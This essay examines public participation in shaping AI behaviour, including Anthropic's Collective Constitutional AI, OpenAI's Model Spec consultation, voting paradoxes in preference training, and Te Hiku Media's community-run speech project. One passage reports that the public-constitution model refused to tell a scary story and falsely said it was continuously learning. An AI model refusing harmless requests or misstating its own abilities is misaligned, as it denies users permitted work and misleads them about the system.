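Since 2023, AI companies have tried several forms of participation, meaning any arrangement that gives people affected by a system a part in designing or governing it. Participation ranges from answering a survey to owning the system. To judge how much power an exercise gives people, we need to know who set the question, who took part, who could overrule the answer, and what changed in a product afterwards.

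The best-documented exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Divya Siddarth, one of the project's founders, had already objected in *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) that AI companies were concentrating money and decisions in the hands of a few engineers. The 2023 exercise gave one of those decisions, the choice of a chatbot's principles, to about 1,000 members of the public.

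### Collective Constitutional AI from recruitment to results

Anthropic's staff normally write the principles for Constitutional AI, the company's training method. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe how they replaced those with principles from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, though it couldn't match them by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without the screen had produced unusable answers. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the screen may have excluded a large part of the public.

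Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements. The researchers asked what rules an AI chatbot should follow and supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and could add their own after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and rules that this kind of training couldn't implement, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity. That left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

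To choose among the statements, software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to 1,094, more than the number of participants given in the paper.) Each statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other. For example, if 98% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would have the support of about 85% of all voters but score only 0.59. A statement that 80% of the larger group and 92% of the smaller one agreed with would have slightly less support overall but score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would be included.

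*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score does give a large dissenting group something close to a veto, but only if the software identifies it as a group. If the larger group included 40 disabled people and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, agreement in that group would fall by less than six percentage points.

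The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, they had 75 principles. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people.

This method selects principles that few people dislike. It excluded a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. Yet such conflicts are the main reason to make the choice collectively. Huang and colleagues admit that they left trade-offs between principles to the model. One principle favours the least dangerous response and another favours going along with the conversation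 "without filter", but nobody voted on which should take priority. The high level of agreement may only mean that nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and friendly, though the researchers hope it means that public participation could transcend partisan divides.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially on disability. Human raters found the models about equally helpful. They seem to have slightly preferred Anthropic's model on harmlessness, choosing it about 53% of the time, although the paper labels this result inconsistently.

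Some of the changes were probably not what voters had in mind. The public's model refused to tell a scary story, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely answered that it was continuously learning. Voters had wanted an AI that learns from its mistakes, but they had also asked several times for honesty.

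*C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows each principle in its constitution. In its tests, models did well on principles about what to avoid but struggled with those about what to do, which make up more than half of the public's principles.

Anthropic had the final say, and both models were for research. In March 2024 it reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic published a new 79-page constitution in January 2026, which the company describes as a statement of "Anthropic's intentions".

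### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge specific answers instead of general principles. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers, and participants had to be able to read English.

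Specific examples avoid one weakness of the Polis exercise, where people could agree that a chatbot should be fair without agreeing on what fairness requires. But they make it harder to tell which general rule people want.

To compare people's views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by the Spec's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. As OpenAI acknowledges, the result depends on how one model interprets rules that are often vague.

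Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to chatbots, lists some of the decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Many participants wanted it to allow more tailored political content, but it refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision.

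OpenAI may well have been right to refuse. Participants judged each case in isolation, and someone who sees nothing wrong with one personalised campaign letter might object to ten million. But OpenAI could have put that argument to them and asked again. It also didn't check its final proposals with them. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

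### The exercises of 2026

More recent exercises have reached many more people but have given them less to decide.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who took part | Who could overrule the result | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
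| Model Spec input (2025) | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | Clearer wording on political content |
| Anthropic Public Record (2026) | Anthropic | Nearly 52,000 Americans | Anthropic, though people voted on no rules | A report on hopes and fears |
| Community Alignment (2026) | Meta's researchers | 15,000 people in five countries | Any developer, by not using the data | An open training dataset |

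The Public Record is an opinion survey. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% of Americans fear job losses from AI and that 48% rank curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. Those answers might affect a company's research priorities, but they don't indicate how a chatbot should rank safety and privacy.

The Community Alignment dataset is more useful for training. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that people's preferences vary much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If every answer on offer is polite and cautious, people who want a blunt one can't show that by choosing among them. The researchers therefore built the dataset from comparisons between more varied answers.

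In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned answers from 92 countries to an existing survey of values into artificial preferences for training. This is an inexpensive way to represent countries that developers tend to ignore, but the people who answered the survey can't correct a model that misrepresents them. Smart and colleagues warn that artificial data and AI judges could close off other ways for people to contest a model's values.

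Governments can give participants more influence. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to a random sample of the population, and about 450 people then discussed online fraud and fake advertisements in small groups. That July the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. The legislature could have ignored the groups, but it is accountable to voters.

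Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, now wants something similar for the whole world. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. A separate campaign, Citizens' Track on AI, seeks a place for community assemblies in international AI governance.

### When majority voting yields no winner

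Even a company that promised to obey the public might not get a usable answer. Suppose three groups of equal size rank safety, expression and privacy as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Safety | Expression | Privacy |
| Group 2 | Expression | Privacy | Safety |
| Group 3 | Privacy | Safety | Expression |

Safety beats expression by two to one, with the votes of groups 1 and 3. Expression beats privacy by the same margin, with the votes of groups 1 and 2, and privacy beats safety with the votes of groups 2 and 3. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

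The company could force a result by holding two votes in a row, but whoever set the order of the votes would pick the winner. If people choose first between safety and expression, safety wins and then loses to privacy. If they start with expression and privacy, expression wins and then loses to safety. If they start with privacy and safety, privacy wins and then loses to expression.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking must do the same. The collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one person's ranking may always decide the result. Collective Constitutional AI avoided voting cycles because people voted on each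 statement separately, but for the same reason it produced no ranking.

Training on human preferences is a form of voting too. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many training datasets assume the Bradley–Terry model, the standard formula behind reward models. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when raters disagree for reasons that its data doesn't record, a reward model trained this way in effect ranks answers by a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point each time a voter places it above another answer.

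Suppose 100 raters consider three replies to a parent who wants to read a teenager's messages. The chatbot could help, help with a warning, or refuse. Fifty-five raters rank the replies in that order. The other 45 prefer help with a warning, then refusal, then plain help. If each rater compares every pair once, plain help wins 110 comparisons, help with a warning wins 145 and refusal wins 45. Training therefore favours help with a warning, even though a majority of raters like plain help best.

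The winning reply may be a good compromise, since 45 people like plain help least. But it won only because the developer's list also included a refusal, which was nobody's first choice. If raters had seen only the two helpful replies, plain help would have won by 55 to 45.

With the three groups above, safety, expression and privacy would all get the same number of points. The reward model would score them equally, as if people were indifferent, even though everyone has a definite ranking.

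*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) argues that a single aligned model rests on an "illusion of consensus" and suggests that companies might personalise answers instead. Personalisation could work well for tone or length, but it can't settle whether a chatbot should help one person find another's home address, because the two people may want different settings. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that for shared safety rules, a system has to make one decision for everybody.

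### Participation as another fix

Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss, Olaitan Awomolo and Laura Forlano argued in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) that participation can itself become a technological fix. They warned of "participation-washing", in which companies present a brief consultation, or people's work on a system, such as labelling images, as if it gave them power. They wanted longer relationships that also benefit participants.

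In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues also saw value in participation but warned against expecting it to solve every problem. Including people's data in a system does not mean they helped shape it. A company can co-opt a participatory project, and such projects can't replace democratic regulation.

By these standards, both Anthropic and OpenAI ran consultations. Anthropic told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but their part was small. OpenAI has written that it invests in public feedback mechanisms to "help keep humanity in control" of AI, but a survey is unlikely to achieve that when the company can set aside the results. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises such exercises for giving participants no power over the final model. This is slightly too strong, because each company adopted at least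 one change, although the company decided which changes to adopt.

The companies also decided what to leave out. Participants in these two exercises could influence how a chatbot answered, but they had no vote on whether to build or release it, or on where to put data centres. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control should extend to a system's infrastructure and objectives. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, wants residents to have a say in where data centres go. Huang and colleagues warn that their own method could distract from the need for public input on a company's other decisions.

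The evidence doesn't establish the bad faith that "washing" suggests. Both companies published their data and listed serious flaws in their methods, which a firm interested only in appearances would have little reason to do. The more common problem may be that even a well-run consultation doesn't change who holds power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that major AI companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

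### Te Hiku Media and community control

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of more control. It had a large archive of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it asked speakers to read phrases aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech. Its first model transcribed about 86% of words correctly, and a later one about 92%. For speech that mixes te reo with English, accuracy was about 82%.

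Te Hiku itself decided that its community needed the tool, and it kept the recordings. Other people can use them only under a licence that requires them to respect Māori values and benefit Māori people, and Te Hiku has refused to hand them over to large technology companies. The project produced a working system, and no outside developer could overrule the result. The project is closer to what Mitra and colleagues want than any of the companies' exercises, although most of the 2,500 speakers contributed their voices and did not write the software.

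Te Hiku's work was expensive. In 2019 the New Zealand government committed NZ$13 million over seven years to the wider language project that Te Hiku leads. By restricting the data, Te Hiku also gave up potential income from selling recordings and made it harder for outside researchers to build on them. Te Hiku objected to OpenAI training its Whisper speech system on internet audio that included Māori, but couldn't prevent it.

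Speech recognition is also an easier case than a chatbot's values, because speakers of te reo can mostly agree on whether a transcript is correct, even though they may disagree about politics or religion.

### Scale, speed and representativeness

Companies can reply that they can't do this for everyone. A hundred projects the size of Te Hiku's would cost NZ$1.3 billion over seven years. The largest AI companies could probably afford that, but they couldn't quickly create a hundred organisations that communities trust. OpenAI found a similar problem in its own exercise. Its automated method missed that participants would want a model to pick up indirect signs of suicidal intent. A human researcher noticed this, but human review becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

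In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) suggests a less demanding approach, in which researchers turn people's reports of their experiences with AI into evaluations that could influence decisions. This could reach many more people, but companies would still decide how to respond.

The pace of AI releases is a weaker excuse for not consulting the public, because a company can carry the same rules over from one model to the next. Companies release models every few months, and careful deliberation can take that long, but the public needs to keep up only with changes to the rules. If criminals find a new way to misuse a chatbot, the company can act at once and consult people afterwards. Public opinion also changes, so one consultation can't settle the rules for good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* lists frequent shifts in public opinion among the difficulties that emerged from an earlier OpenAI programme,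 which funded ten teams to test democratic methods.

A random sample of 1,000 people measures a yes-or-no opinion to within about three percentage points, however large the population is, though critics often object that so few people can't represent a country or the world. Sample size becomes a problem when the sample has to represent many separate groups. A third of OpenAI's participants were in the United States, which left an average of about 37 for each of the other 18 countries. Even a perfectly random sample of 37 is accurate only to within about 16 points. Bias is harder to fix than a small sample, because adding more people who read English still leaves out everyone who doesn't.

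Te Hiku's volunteers weren't a representative sample either. The organization's claim to act for its community rests on its ties to the tribes, much as a parliament's rests on elections.

### Whether people accept the results

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues measured bias, ability, political opinions, helpfulness and harmlessness. None of these shows whether people think a company may impose its rules on them, so the study didn't measure legitimacy. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* nevertheless cites it as showing that public constitutions can match or exceed developers' constitutions in legitimacy. OpenAI names legitimacy as a goal of its own exercise and worries that automating so many of the steps may undermine it.

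A few other projects have asked participants what they thought of the process. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman reported on an OpenAI-funded process in which 500 Americans discussed how a chatbot should answer divisive questions, including one about abortion. About 89% felt the process represented them well, and the same share thought the result was fair, even if other participants hadn't voted their own value the wisest. In 2022 Meta held discussions about bullying in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries, and it reported that 82% of participants recommended using the format for future decisions.

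These figures are encouraging, particularly because some people who called the first result fair had not got their way. But all of them had agreed to take part and spent time on the process, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than other people would be. They also answered before living with the consequences.

Much less is known about the wider public. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll which found that half of American voters think AI is moving too fast. But people can want a say and still reject what 1,000 strangers decide for them. A survey could test this by showing everyone the same chatbot rules and telling a random half that a company wrote them and the rest that a public panel did. The most informative answers would come from people who dislike the rules, because a fair process is supposed to give even them a reason to accept the result.
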